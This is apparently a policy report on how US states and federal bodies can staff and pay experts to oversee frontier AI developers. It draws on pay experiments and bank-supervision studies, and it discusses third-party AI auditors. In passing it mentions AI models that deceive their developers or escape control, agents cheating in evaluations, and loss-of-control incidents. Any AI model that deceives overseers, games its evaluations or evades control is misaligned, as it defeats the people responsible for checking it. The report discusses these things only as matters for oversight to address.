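The main federal recruitment scheme for technologists is Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025. It planned a first intake of about 1,000 people, mostly early-career, with salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The bottom of that range almost equals California's maximum salary for an IT Specialist III. The 1,000 was a target, so it does not show how many recruits have started work or can evaluate an AI model.

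Tech Force is helping the Treasury Department replace some of the staff it has lost. Treasury has lost 33,000 employees since January 2025, nearly 2,200 of them in IT management, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). Colleen Heller-Stein, who runs the department's shared services, said it had relied heavily on Tech Force. If the whole planned first intake had gone to Treasury, it would have replaced less than half of the lost IT staff, and only for two years.

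Treasury is relevant to frontier AI because Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security gave instructions to its secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Someone who managed the department's networks for 15 years might not be good at evaluating models but would know which systems an AI agent could damage, while a two-year recruit may be better at evaluating models but would have to learn about those systems.

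### A regulator with its own pay scale

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, doesn't need these exceptions. Congress exempted it from the General Schedule in 2002 and told it to seek pay comparable to that of other federal financial regulators. Senior SEC staff can earn well above $197,200, and the commission can set a salary without asking another agency to certify a shortage.

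Fees on securities trades cover the SEC's costs. Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend, and the SEC adjusts the fee rate to raise about that amount. New York funds DIGIT in a similar way, but unlike the SEC, DIGIT has no law that lets it set its own salaries.

New York could add that half with a short amendment, perhaps one requiring the Department of Financial Services to pay DIGIT's technical staff in line with CAISI and UK AISI, the public bodies most likely to want the same people. At CAISI's senior rate of $169,279, five technical readers would cost about $288,000 a year more in salary than at the grade 27 hiring rate. If five developers split that equally, each would pay about $58,000 a year. Moving a whole staff to the new scale, as the SEC did, would answer the unions' likely objection to special treatment for AI specialists, but it would be much more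 expensive.

Despite good pay and industry funding, the SEC's workforce shrank by about 15% in 2025, largely because the new administration offered staff money to resign or retire early.

### Four public bodies compared

The table compares CAISI and UK AISI with the two states. CAISI's entry on access comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. For the states, top pay is the maximum for a plausible technical classification or grade, excluding executive assignments and exempt appointments.

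| | CAISI | UK AISI | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Unknown; probably around 30 | More than 100 | Unknown; ten posts proposed for SB 53, none clearly for technical reading | Unknown; DIGIT's first full-time hire is a lawyer |
| Top technical pay | $197,200 on the ordinary scale; $228,000 for senior scientific posts | £145,000 (about $195,000), excluding senior leaders | $163,596 | $222,485 |
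| Funding source | Congress, plus a temporary loan | National government | General Fund | State budget, with a charge on large developers |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, from several developers | None under SB 53 | None under the RAISE Act |
| Power to compel | None of its own | None | Developers must disclose and report; fines through the courts | Same, plus power to write rules |

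CAISI and UK AISI, the two bodies that can test unreleased models, cannot order a developer to do anything. If they discovered a dangerous ability, they would have to rely on persuasion, or on another part of government, to get it fixed. California and New York are the two states that can take a developer to court, but they have no right to test its models. They could therefore catch a developer that breaks a promise without being able to tell whether the promise was adequate.

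Other parts of the federal government have strong powers. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. CAISI's agreements look more fragile. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, but in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the web page describing the three new agreements, Transformer reported. The removal makes it harder for a state to learn what the federal government has tested, though it doesn't by itself cancel the agreements.

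New York's top pay figure is higher than CAISI's ordinary pay ceiling, but this is not an advantage. The New York figure is the maximum for grade 37, which new hires usually cannot get, whereas NIST has budgeted for evaluation scientists at CAISI.

### The $100 million bill

Congress has two proposals to put CAISI into law, with very different funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. That is $7 million less than NIST had requested for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, called the amount insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet say how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's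 cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supports more money and promised to work on the figure.

The second proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year. Fox-Sowell reported that it was still a discussion draft on November 18, 2026. Its backers expect to introduce it and split it into separate bills for different committees. It appears to be the bipartisan draft that, according to Roll Call, Obernolte is leading with Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. That draft would also override many state AI laws, and a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it for that reason.

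An authorization only permits Congress to spend money. A separate appropriations act has to provide it each year, and can provide less or nothing. As of June, the House's draft spending plan for 2027 would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, so any large increase for CAISI would have to come out of a smaller total unless Congress changed the plan. The $100 million is close to what IFP thinks CAISI needs. After talking to people at leading evaluation organizations, IFP priced each of the center's assigned tasks and estimated that a fully equipped center would cost $84 million and a minimal one $26 million.

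### Whether to pool expertise in Washington

The best reason to pool expertise is that few people have it. Ten states with three technical readers each would employ about as many specialists as CAISI has now, and all 30 would read documents from the same handful of developers. One federal team could test each model once and gain experience with all of them. It could also work with weapons scientists at the Energy Department and use classified intelligence, which IFP considers necessary for judging some of the most serious risks. State offices couldn't do that routinely, even if they raised salaries.

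Pooling would also save money, because much of the cost of testing is the same whether one state or 50 use the result. IFP's fully equipped center would cost about eight times DIGIT's budget, and no state is likely to spend that much on frontier AI.

But CAISI's tasks overlap only partly with what the states need to know. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's national security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The state laws cover those risks and also models that deceive their developers or escape their control. CAISI does study related problems, and its research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, but its stated priorities don't guarantee that it would help an official decide whether a particular deception was a critical safety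 incident.

The events of 2026 are a more serious objection. The administration stopped publication of NIST's AI work and replaced a director without a vote in Congress, and it could do the same at a center with $100 million. An unpublished evaluation is of almost no use to a state official who has no access to the models. NIST's AI positions grew that year, so a state that watched only staff numbers would have wrongly concluded that federal expertise was becoming more dependable.

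A law establishing CAISI would offer some protection, since an administration could not abolish the center on its own. The law would help the states more if it also required CAISI to publish its evaluations and gave the director a fixed term. Both provisions would have drawbacks. Some findings about weapons or network intrusion are too dangerous to publish, and the White House may ignore a director it distrusts.

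States also have a conflict with the federal government that British regulators do not have with UK AISI. Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state that relied entirely on CAISI might have to ask one part of the administration for evidence to defend its law against a challenge from another.

Politics can also disrupt state offices. New York's legislature halved the governor's request for DIGIT before the office had hired anyone full-time, and a new governor could lose interest in it. But the states would not all change policy at once, while a single decision in Washington can cut off every state that relies on the same center. CSIS also sees value in this variety because states can try different rules before Congress settles on a national one.

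Pooling makes most sense for independent testing, where computing power, secret information and early access matter most. It makes less sense for technical reading, which takes a few people and a modest salary budget, and which a state would need anyway to understand a federal test result. The $100 million draft is risky for states because it would give them a better-funded federal center while Congress overrode many of their AI laws. If a later administration silenced the center, states could have neither its findings nor the legal authority to demand their own.

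## Research on whether pay and staffing change what regulators achieve

A state that hires technical staff will not necessarily regulate better. Higher salaries might attract people who care less about the public, and a larger staff might spend its time on formal checks. The AI laws are too new to provide enough evidence, so the most useful evidence comes from other public jobs. Economists have run recruitment experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, and studied US bank supervision agencies that lost staff or took turns rating the same banks.

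### Higher pay and who applies

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents to identify and report missing public services in 167 of the country's most marginalized municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. A random draw set the wage at 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 towns and 3,750 pesos in 41 others. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation, and the program chose at random among those who met a minimum reasoning score.

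| Measure | At 3,750 pesos | Change at 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per town | 18.1 | +4.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Applicants' previous monthly wage | 3,480 pesos | +819 pesos |
| Score on a 12-question reasoning test | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| Index of public-service motivation | 0 (the baseline) | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Applicants who had done charity work in the past year | 60.5% | −9.6 percentage points |
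| Selected candidates who took the job | 42.9% | +15.1 percentage points |

The higher wage attracted people whom other employers valued more. The number of applicants per town who had earned over 5,500 pesos in their last job roughly doubled.

Higher pay also helped to fill posts. With a 33% raise, applications rose by 26.3% and the share of chosen candidates who accepted rose by 35.2%. Together, these increases would raise the number of hires by about 71% (1.263 × 1.352 − 1). That is an elasticity of about 2.15, meaning that each 1% of extra pay brings in roughly 2% more staff. However, the rise in applications could be due to chance, and without it the elasticity is only 1.07.

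Few candidates turned the job down at either wage. The higher wage mainly reduced the share of candidates recruiters could no longer reach, by 13.5 percentage points. Recruiters had waited only three to four weeks after the exam to call, but still could not reach about a third of the people they had chosen. A 90-day hiring process, like California's when it goes well, gives candidates much longer to find another job.

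At the lower wage, every extra 10 kilometers between a candidate's home and the post cut the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, but at the higher wage distance made almost no difference.

The result is hard to apply to AI because the raise took the job from 12% below applicants' average previous pay of 4,276 pesos to 17% above it. The same 33% raise would lift New York's grade 27 hiring rate from $111,708 to about $149,000, still 30% below the middle of Google DeepMind's range for its risk assessment post. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job at the time, whereas most evaluation researchers would have to leave one. The experiment also covered only recruitment, so it can't show whether the better-paid agents did better work.

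### Whether pay drives out public spirit

Officials often defend low public salaries by arguing that low pay screens out people motivated only by money. Researchers call the opposite quality public-service motivation. They usually measure it with a questionnaire by the political scientist James Perry, in which people rate their agreement with 40 statements about civic duty, compassion, self-sacrifice and similar topics. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, reviews of the research suggest that people who score higher tend to perform better in public jobs, though the size of the effect is still under study.

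Their model of the choice is simple. A person accepts a public job if

w + π ≥ v + ε

where w is the public wage, π is what the person would give up in pay for the sake of public service, v is what they can normally earn elsewhere, and ε is luck in the job market. Leaving luck aside, a researcher with an offer of $213,500 would accept a state salary of $111,708 only if public service were worth at least $101,792 a year to them. If the state paid $149,000, about $64,500 would be enough. Higher pay therefore admits less devoted people at any given level of ability, but it also admits abler people. If ability and devotion tend to go together in the population, average motivation among applicants can rise.

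In Mexico, applicants' public service motivation was not lower at the higher wage, at least on Perry's index. The evidence that it was higher is weak, because the researchers tested many measures at once and the gain is only marginally significant after correcting for this. Applicants at the higher wage were also less likely to have done charity work. Applicants completed the questionnaire as part of a job application, so they had a reason to sound public-spirited, but that reason was much the same at both wages.

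*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports an experiment in Uganda on how the nonprofit BRAC recruited village health promoters, who sell goods and give health advice. In a sample of 4,863 potential applicants, higher expected earnings brought in 36% more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill, but discouraged the most public-spirited candidates, who stay longer in the job and perform better. People knew little about the new post and took high pay as a sign that it did less for the community. Their expectations about hours and difficulty did not change, according to Deserranno's 2015 article for the World Economic Forum.

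This mechanism probably matters less for a regulator. A village health promoter earns partly from sales, so a promise of high earnings makes the job look commercial, but most people would know that New York's Department of Financial Services is a government agency. Applicants may still not know what a technical reader does. An advert that explains how a reader could expose an unsafe model would make them less likely to judge the job by its salary.

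The Zambian experiment followed recruits into their jobs. In 2010 the government created a civil service position for rural health workers, with two workers in each of 167 communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the recruitment posters by district. One poster advertised the chance to serve the community, and the other advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career". Neither listed a salary. After hiring, all recruits received the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so later differences between the groups should come from who applied rather than what the job offered.

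The career poster attracted applicants who were more able but on average less public-spirited. But public spirit was equally high under both posters among the most able applicants, the group from which the selection panels mainly hired. A plausible reason is that very able people have good alternatives and would apply only if the work mattered to them. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of underweight children under five fell by 25% compared with the other districts.

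Their success depended on panels that could recognize ability. If the panels had hired at random, the staff would have been more able but less public-spirited. A state AI office runs that risk if it raises its salary offer before it has anyone who can judge a machine learning researcher. It could cheaply address this by borrowing an expert interviewer for a few days.

The Zambian study varied career prospects, not pay, so its health gains do not show what higher salaries would achieve. Health workers could hope to become nurses or doctors and keep their salary during training. The gains do suggest that a state should offer technical staff a route to promotion. By 2019 only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for such training, so the prospect of promotion had not drawn many away from their posts.

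### What savings banks did when their supervisors left

The clearest evidence on staffing comes from the Federal Home Loan Bank that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983. It was one of twelve regional banks that supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for homes. In 1980 these associations held about a quarter of the assets of US deposit-taking institutions. The bank, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, moved at short notice and offered meager relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, and most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. That left two field agents to supervise almost 500 associations.

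*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) treats the move as a natural experiment. Texas had wanted the headquarters since the 1950s, and the official reason for the move was better transport, so the loss of staff was unrelated to the condition of the associations. Federally chartered associations in the district also followed the same national rules as those in other districts. The paper compares the change in their risky real estate investments with the change at federally chartered associations in other districts, from the end of 1981 to mid-1985.

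As a share of assets, these investments, mainly commercial property and construction loans, rose about 3.5 percentage points more in the unsupervised district, after adjustments for local conditions. The gap grew to more than seven points by the end of 1985. Associations in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger than it was. Many had so little capital that even modest losses on the extra loans could have made them insolvent.

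Oil prices fell in these years, and several states in the district depended on oil. But the same pattern appeared when the paper compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, two states where oil mattered little. Ordinary commercial banks in the district, which faced the same economy but had different supervisors, took no extra risk.

The extra risk stopped growing once supervision returned. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort, and enforcement actions then rose to 76% above the previous year's level. The borrowed staff had no history with the associations, so supervisors who start without local knowledge can apparently still restrain risk if they have enough authority and numbers.

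Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the federal insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is much less certain than the finding that risky lending rose. It combines the estimated changes in risk with failure patterns from other districts, and the total of 24 seems to come from applying the result to all of the nearly 500 associations, including state-chartered ones that the main comparison left out. The finding that failures in the district cost more is better supported. Failed associations there were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the legal capital minimum a year before they closed, which suggests that nobody acted in time.

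The old system split the work between examiners and supervisors, much like the split between formal checks and technical reading. Examiners checked financial reports for compliance with the rules and could not question what a loan was worth. Supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards to change course. The move removed nearly all the supervisors at once, while the loss of examiners was less severe. This suggests that the loss of supervisors' judgment caused much of the damage, but the study can't fully separate the two losses because examinations per association also fell by 28%. The version published in 2021 attributes the effects to the loss of supervision and examination together.

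Inexperience was also part of the problem. Trainees made up 43% of examiners in the district in 1984, compared with 22% nationwide, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. An office that replaces its staff quickly may fill every position well before it can do the work.

Smaller changes in supervision also seem to matter. When a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby, according to *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor, the researchers wrote in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking* (2017). They think distance makes it harder for supervisors to learn things that financial statements leave out. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* found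 that the largest banks in a region get more attention from supervisors than similar banks that rank lower in their own regions, and that these top-ranked banks hold less risky loans without growing more slowly or earning less.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

It is difficult to test whether state officials apply a rule as strictly as federal ones, because companies often choose their regulator. US banking allows a comparison on the same banks, because state and federal examiners have alternated at many state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, with examinations usually 12 or 18 months apart. Both use the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

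Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners made slightly more than half of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the rating of management, which leaves the most room for discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital after a federal examination.

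The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' association, objected strongly to an earlier draft. CSBS (2012) wrote that state and federal examinations are not independent, because the examiners share their findings and often agree on ratings. It also rejected the premise that a harsher rating must be correct, arguing that state examiners know local conditions and can often fix a problem without a downgrade.

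The first objection is minor. Cooperation should make the two sides' ratings more alike, so a large remaining gap is, if anything, an underestimate. The second is harder to answer. Agarwal and colleagues show that a bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had previously rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. But a problem bank is one that regulators rate 4 or 5, so the outcome also depends on their own ratings. Bank failures are better evidence. More banks failed in states with more lenient examiners, but this correlation between states can't show that leniency caused the failures.

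The researchers then looked for reasons for the gap by comparing states.

| Possible reason | Measure | Association with state leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | State unemployment | Gap about 50% wider for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Concern for the local economy | House prices | Gap about 20% wider for a fall in price growth of one standard deviation |
| Lack of skill | Share of budget spent on training | Gap about 10% wider where spending was one standard deviation lower |
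| Lack of skill | Share of examiners with over five years' experience | Gap wider where fewer were experienced |
| Lack of resources | Examiners per bank | No clear relation |
| Lack of resources | Budget relative to bank assets | No clear relation |
| Corruption | Convictions of officials and rankings of state integrity | No clear relation |

Local unemployment had the largest effect. State examiners were most lenient with banks when the local economy was weak, which is when bad loans are most dangerous and closing a bank does the most local harm. The data can't show whether examiners acted out of concern for jobs or under pressure from politicians. In one version of the analysis, examiners were more lenient where the legislature controlled their agency's funds, but that result disappeared when the researchers considered all the explanations together.

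The rating study found no relation with examiner numbers, but this can be consistent with the Dallas episode because the two studies cover very different staffing levels. Every state in the rating study had a functioning banking department, while the Dallas office had two field agents for an area that should have had dozens. Going from almost no supervisors to an adequate number can matter a great deal even if a department with 60 examiners is no tougher than one with 50.

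### The prospect of a job in industry

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, but also a reason to impress it, because a company may prefer to hire the examiner who found the problem that everyone else missed. Both motives are plausible. States that lose many examiners to industry should be more lenient with banks if officials use leniency to win future jobs, and tougher if industry rewards skill and rigor.

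Agarwal and colleagues used online résumés to estimate the share of former state examiners who had moved into finance. States with a higher share were less lenient. A difference of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a change of about 25% in the gap between state and federal ratings. Experienced examiners, who should have the best chance of getting a bank job, were also more common in the less lenient states. Both results fit the view that industry hires skilled examiners, and the researchers reject the revolving door as an explanation for state leniency.

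This evidence provides only moderate support. The researchers use the same figure to measure examiners' quality and their prospects in industry, so a state could have very good examiners who were each slightly too lenient toward a likely employer. Tough examinations may also create the industry jobs, because banks that fear a downgrade will pay for someone who knows how examiners think. A more direct test would follow individual examiners and check whether they gave better ratings to the banks that later hired them.

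State regulators were about 30% more lenient toward banks one standard deviation larger than average. One possible explanation is that large banks pay higher fees to state regulators and can more easily leave by switching to a federal charter. Large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, which, according to the study, could explain the result equally well. New York's AI office will also be funded by charges on the companies it oversees, but a large frontier developer can't avoid the charge by choosing another regulator for the same activity.

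AI differs from banking most in having far fewer possible employers. The United States has thousands of banks, so an examiner who offends one can work for another. A technical reader who wants to return to a frontier lab has only a few choices and may be reading documents from all of them. The temptation to be lenient could therefore be greater than it was for bank examiners. Conflict-of-interest rules can limit what officials do after they leave, but they can't stop officials from hoping for a lab job while still in their posts. A state could reduce the risk by having two people assess each summary separately and record their reasons before comparing notes.

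### What carries over to AI offices

Bank supervisors can enter a bank, read its loan files and question its managers. When they returned to the Dallas district in 1986, they could tell savings and loan associations to change their practices and had legal powers to back up those instructions. State AI officials have no comparable right to inspect a model. An extra technical reader at a state agency will therefore probably achieve less than an extra bank supervisor, at least until officials can demand more evidence when a reader has doubts.

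Banking also has widely accepted measures. Researchers could see from savings associations' construction loans that they had taken more risk, and could check later which ones had failed. A developer's safety framework has no equivalent of a loan-to-asset ratio, and catastrophes are too rare to show which readers were right. An AI office could work well or badly for years without anyone being able to prove it. It would have to judge its readers by smaller signs, such as whether independent testers later confirmed the flaws those readers had pointed out.

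The professions differ just as much in size. The other Home Loan Bank districts could lend 250 people for six weeks. CAISI has about 30 staff and UK AISI just over 100 technical staff, so no state could borrow on that scale after a wave of resignations. A ratio of staff to companies would not show this weakness. In the later years of the savings crisis, a supervisor normally handled at most three associations. Two technical readers for five large developers would meet that standard, even though the office could not replace either of them quickly.

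The evidence is strongest for headcount, but only for the difference between having almost nobody and having enough people to do the job. A state without a technical reader should therefore expect far more from its first two than from its ninth and tenth. The bank ratings suggest that once an office is running, training and experience matter more than headcount, which favors keeping good readers over adding inexperienced ones.

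The evidence on pay concerns recruitment more than results. In experiments, higher wages attracted abler applicants in Mexico and filled vacancies in Mexico and Uganda, but neither experiment involved regulators or salaries near those at frontier labs. Closing the salary gap with Google DeepMind for five New York readers would cost $509,000 a year, which could instead pay four or five more readers at the grade 27 hiring rate. None of these studies compares those two uses of the money. If suitable people refuse the grade 27 salary, though, the extra posts will stay empty or go to people who can't do technical reading, and the raise would be the better choice.

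Higher pay and more staff would not necessarily protect regulators from local political pressure. The bank study shows that state examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and it is reasonable to expect something similar in AI. The risk is greater in California than in New York because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Jobs and tax revenue from a successful lab stay largely in the state, while the harm from a dangerous model could fall anywhere. California's officials would face the most pressure during an industry slump, when developers might cut spending on safety just as officials were worrying about layoffs.

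Federal examiners conducted every other examination of state-chartered banks, so they could notice problems that the state had excused. No federal body has a legal duty to check how California or New York interprets a developer's documents. The two states could partly make up for this by checking each other, because the same large developers will send risk summaries to both. If their confidentiality rules allow it, each office could assess a summary independently and then compare conclusions with the other. This could show whether California was consistently more forgiving of companies based there, which would be hard for either office to see alone.

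## Obtaining expertise without matching lab pay

States can get technical help from private auditors, contractors, universities, other governments and AI models without paying lab salaries themselves. To use this help well, a state still needs at least one or two employees who understand model evaluations and can choose outside experts and judge their work. Illinois requires large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, while California's new law doesn't require developers to hire auditors or auditors to report their findings to the state.

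### How SB 813 works

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It allows California's Government Operations Agency to designate private bodies as independent verification organizations, or verifiers for short, which assess the risks of AI systems and models. SB 813 gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules. The process has five steps:

1. The agency convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and reports their findings to the legislature.
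2. It publishes criteria for verifiers. At a minimum, it must consider whether they can assess risks, have staff with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess.
3. An auditor applies, giving its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
4. The agency decides whether to designate the auditor. It can later suspend or end the designation under procedures that cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and doubts about competence.
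5. The verifier reports every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

The law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, though those that do may gain a small advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

The yearly report covers the verifier's methods, funding and governance, but not its findings about particular models. If a verifier concluded that a developer's bioweapons test was far too easy, SB 813 would not require it to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

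Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. In one, the Attorney General would have designated the private bodies, and courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of those bodies had certified its model. Another would have created a state commission to provide technical expertise on AI and charge verifiers fees to cover its costs. The final law includes neither the commission nor the fees. The official cost estimates for the earlier versions were vague.

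The agency's hardest technical task will be judging the methods that applicants propose. Two people who had built model evaluations could probably do this for a handful of applicants. Without such people, the agency could confirm that an applicant had described a method but could not tell whether it was any good.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

On September 18, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved the deadline for the verifier rules up by eight months, to May 1, 2027. It also required the agency to complete the first steps toward a register of AI auditors, under the companion law AB 1405, by December 1, 2027. Newsom will have left office by both dates. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could revoke the order, but SB 813's own deadline would still apply.

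Even on the faster schedule, verifiers will come too late for the first documents. If the agency designated a verifier on the day it published the rules, the first yearly report would arrive in May 2028 at the earliest. By then, large developers on New York's default schedule would have sent five rounds of quarterly summaries.

The order also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on whether California should:

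- place verifiers inside large developers' labs for regular audits and evaluations
- require independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with verifiers checking that it works
- count more cases of lost control over a model as critical safety incidents.

*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four outside experts who advised on the answers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. They have strong qualifications for designing an oversight system. None of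 their biographies mentions building model evaluations, though the governor's office said the group would consult technical researchers.

The recommendations California published on November 18 include mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) adds that the state would license verifiers and that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

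Most of these changes need new legislation, which lawmakers could introduce starting December 7. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Independent testing would save the state work, but the power to shut down models would add some. An official who receives an incident report on a Friday night may have a few hours to decide whether a model is out of control or has just malfunctioned. A wrong decision could leave a dangerous model running or cut off a service that millions of people use. The state could ask a verifier for advice, but it would be safer to have an employee on call who could question that advice.

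### Who is qualified to verify

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter five days before the final vote. One of its main objections was that the bill set few objective qualifications for verifiers. Applicants don't need minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognized body or independent proof that their methods work. BSA warned that a state designation would still give verifiers credibility with customers, courts and the public. It wanted California to rely on international standards and existing accreditation systems instead.

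Supporters' earlier, general arguments answer part of this. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that independent experts should write the standards because they could adapt them as the technology changed. The same reasoning supports leaving the qualifications to an agency that can revise them. The Assembly's privacy committee added that earlier attempts to require audits had failed mainly because no system existed for deciding who could perform them. If California waited for a mature auditing profession before setting up such a system, it could wait a long time.

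BSA is right that the law requires the agency to "consider" whether a verifier has enough technical expertise but doesn't define "enough". Requiring long experience, one of the alternatives BSA lists, would exclude most specialists in a field this young, and might favor large accounting firms that have audited many companies but never tested a frontier model. Accreditation, another alternative on the list, helps only if the accrediting body can recognize a good evaluation.

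A practical test would be better evidence of skill. The agency could give every applicant the same evaluation report with several planted flaws, such as a misleading percentage or a missing comparison group, and see who found them. One experienced evaluation researcher could write the test in a few weeks, and the agency would need that researcher to mark it too.

### Licensed audits in New York and elsewhere

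A New York proposal for state-licensed audits would go beyond the RAISE Act, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. The table compares four other approaches. The details for Illinois and the federal draft come from the privacy committee's analysis.

| Approach | Mandatory for developers? | Frequency | Control over auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | No | None set | State agency designates verifiers |
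| California, November recommendations | Yes | Throughout training, development and use | State licenses verifiers and can revoke licenses |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | Yearly | Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards |
| Federal draft, Great American AI Act | Yes, for large developers | Twice a year | Federal center licenses verifiers |

Illinois is now one of three states with a frontier AI law, along with California and New York, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which made audits mandatory, while OpenAI's trade group was opposing voluntary audits in another state.

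Illinois auditors must report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any significant departures and assess the company's internal controls. This work is mostly legal review. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the test it promised without asking whether the test was hard enough. Still, large developers must publish summaries of the findings, and the Illinois law largely mirrors SB 53, so lawyers in California and New York could learn at no cost whether a developer had broken its own framework.

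A license would give New York more control over auditors than Illinois has. The Department of Financial Services already licenses virtual currency companies, so it knows how to process applications, examine license holders and punish misconduct. But a license is evidence of competence only if the licensing body can test for it. Accountants take a standard exam on settled rules, while AI evaluators, as Cotra pointed out, lack agreed methods for measuring some of the most serious risks. If DIGIT had no technical staff, its license would mainly show that an auditor was independent and had completed the application.

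### Whether there are enough auditors

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly audits to SB 53 but delaying them until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. The White House has set an earlier deadline of December 31, 2026, by which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

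No official count of qualified auditors exists, but a rough estimate of demand is possible. Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's chief executive wants outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If testing each of these four risks took three people, one company would need 12 people and six companies would need 72. Seventy-two is more than twice CAISI's estimated staff and nearly three-quarters of UK AISI's technical staff.

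The estimate could easily be too high or too low. If each team reviewed three companies in turn, 24 people would be enough. An ordinary accounting firm could also fulfill the promise to the White House by checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which would need hardly any of the scarce specialists. But METR called its review relatively lightweight, and verifiers who worked full-time inside each lab would be much harder to share.

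Politics further reduces the supply of evaluators. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many members working on AI safety. An auditor whom California trusts might therefore be unacceptable to the White House.

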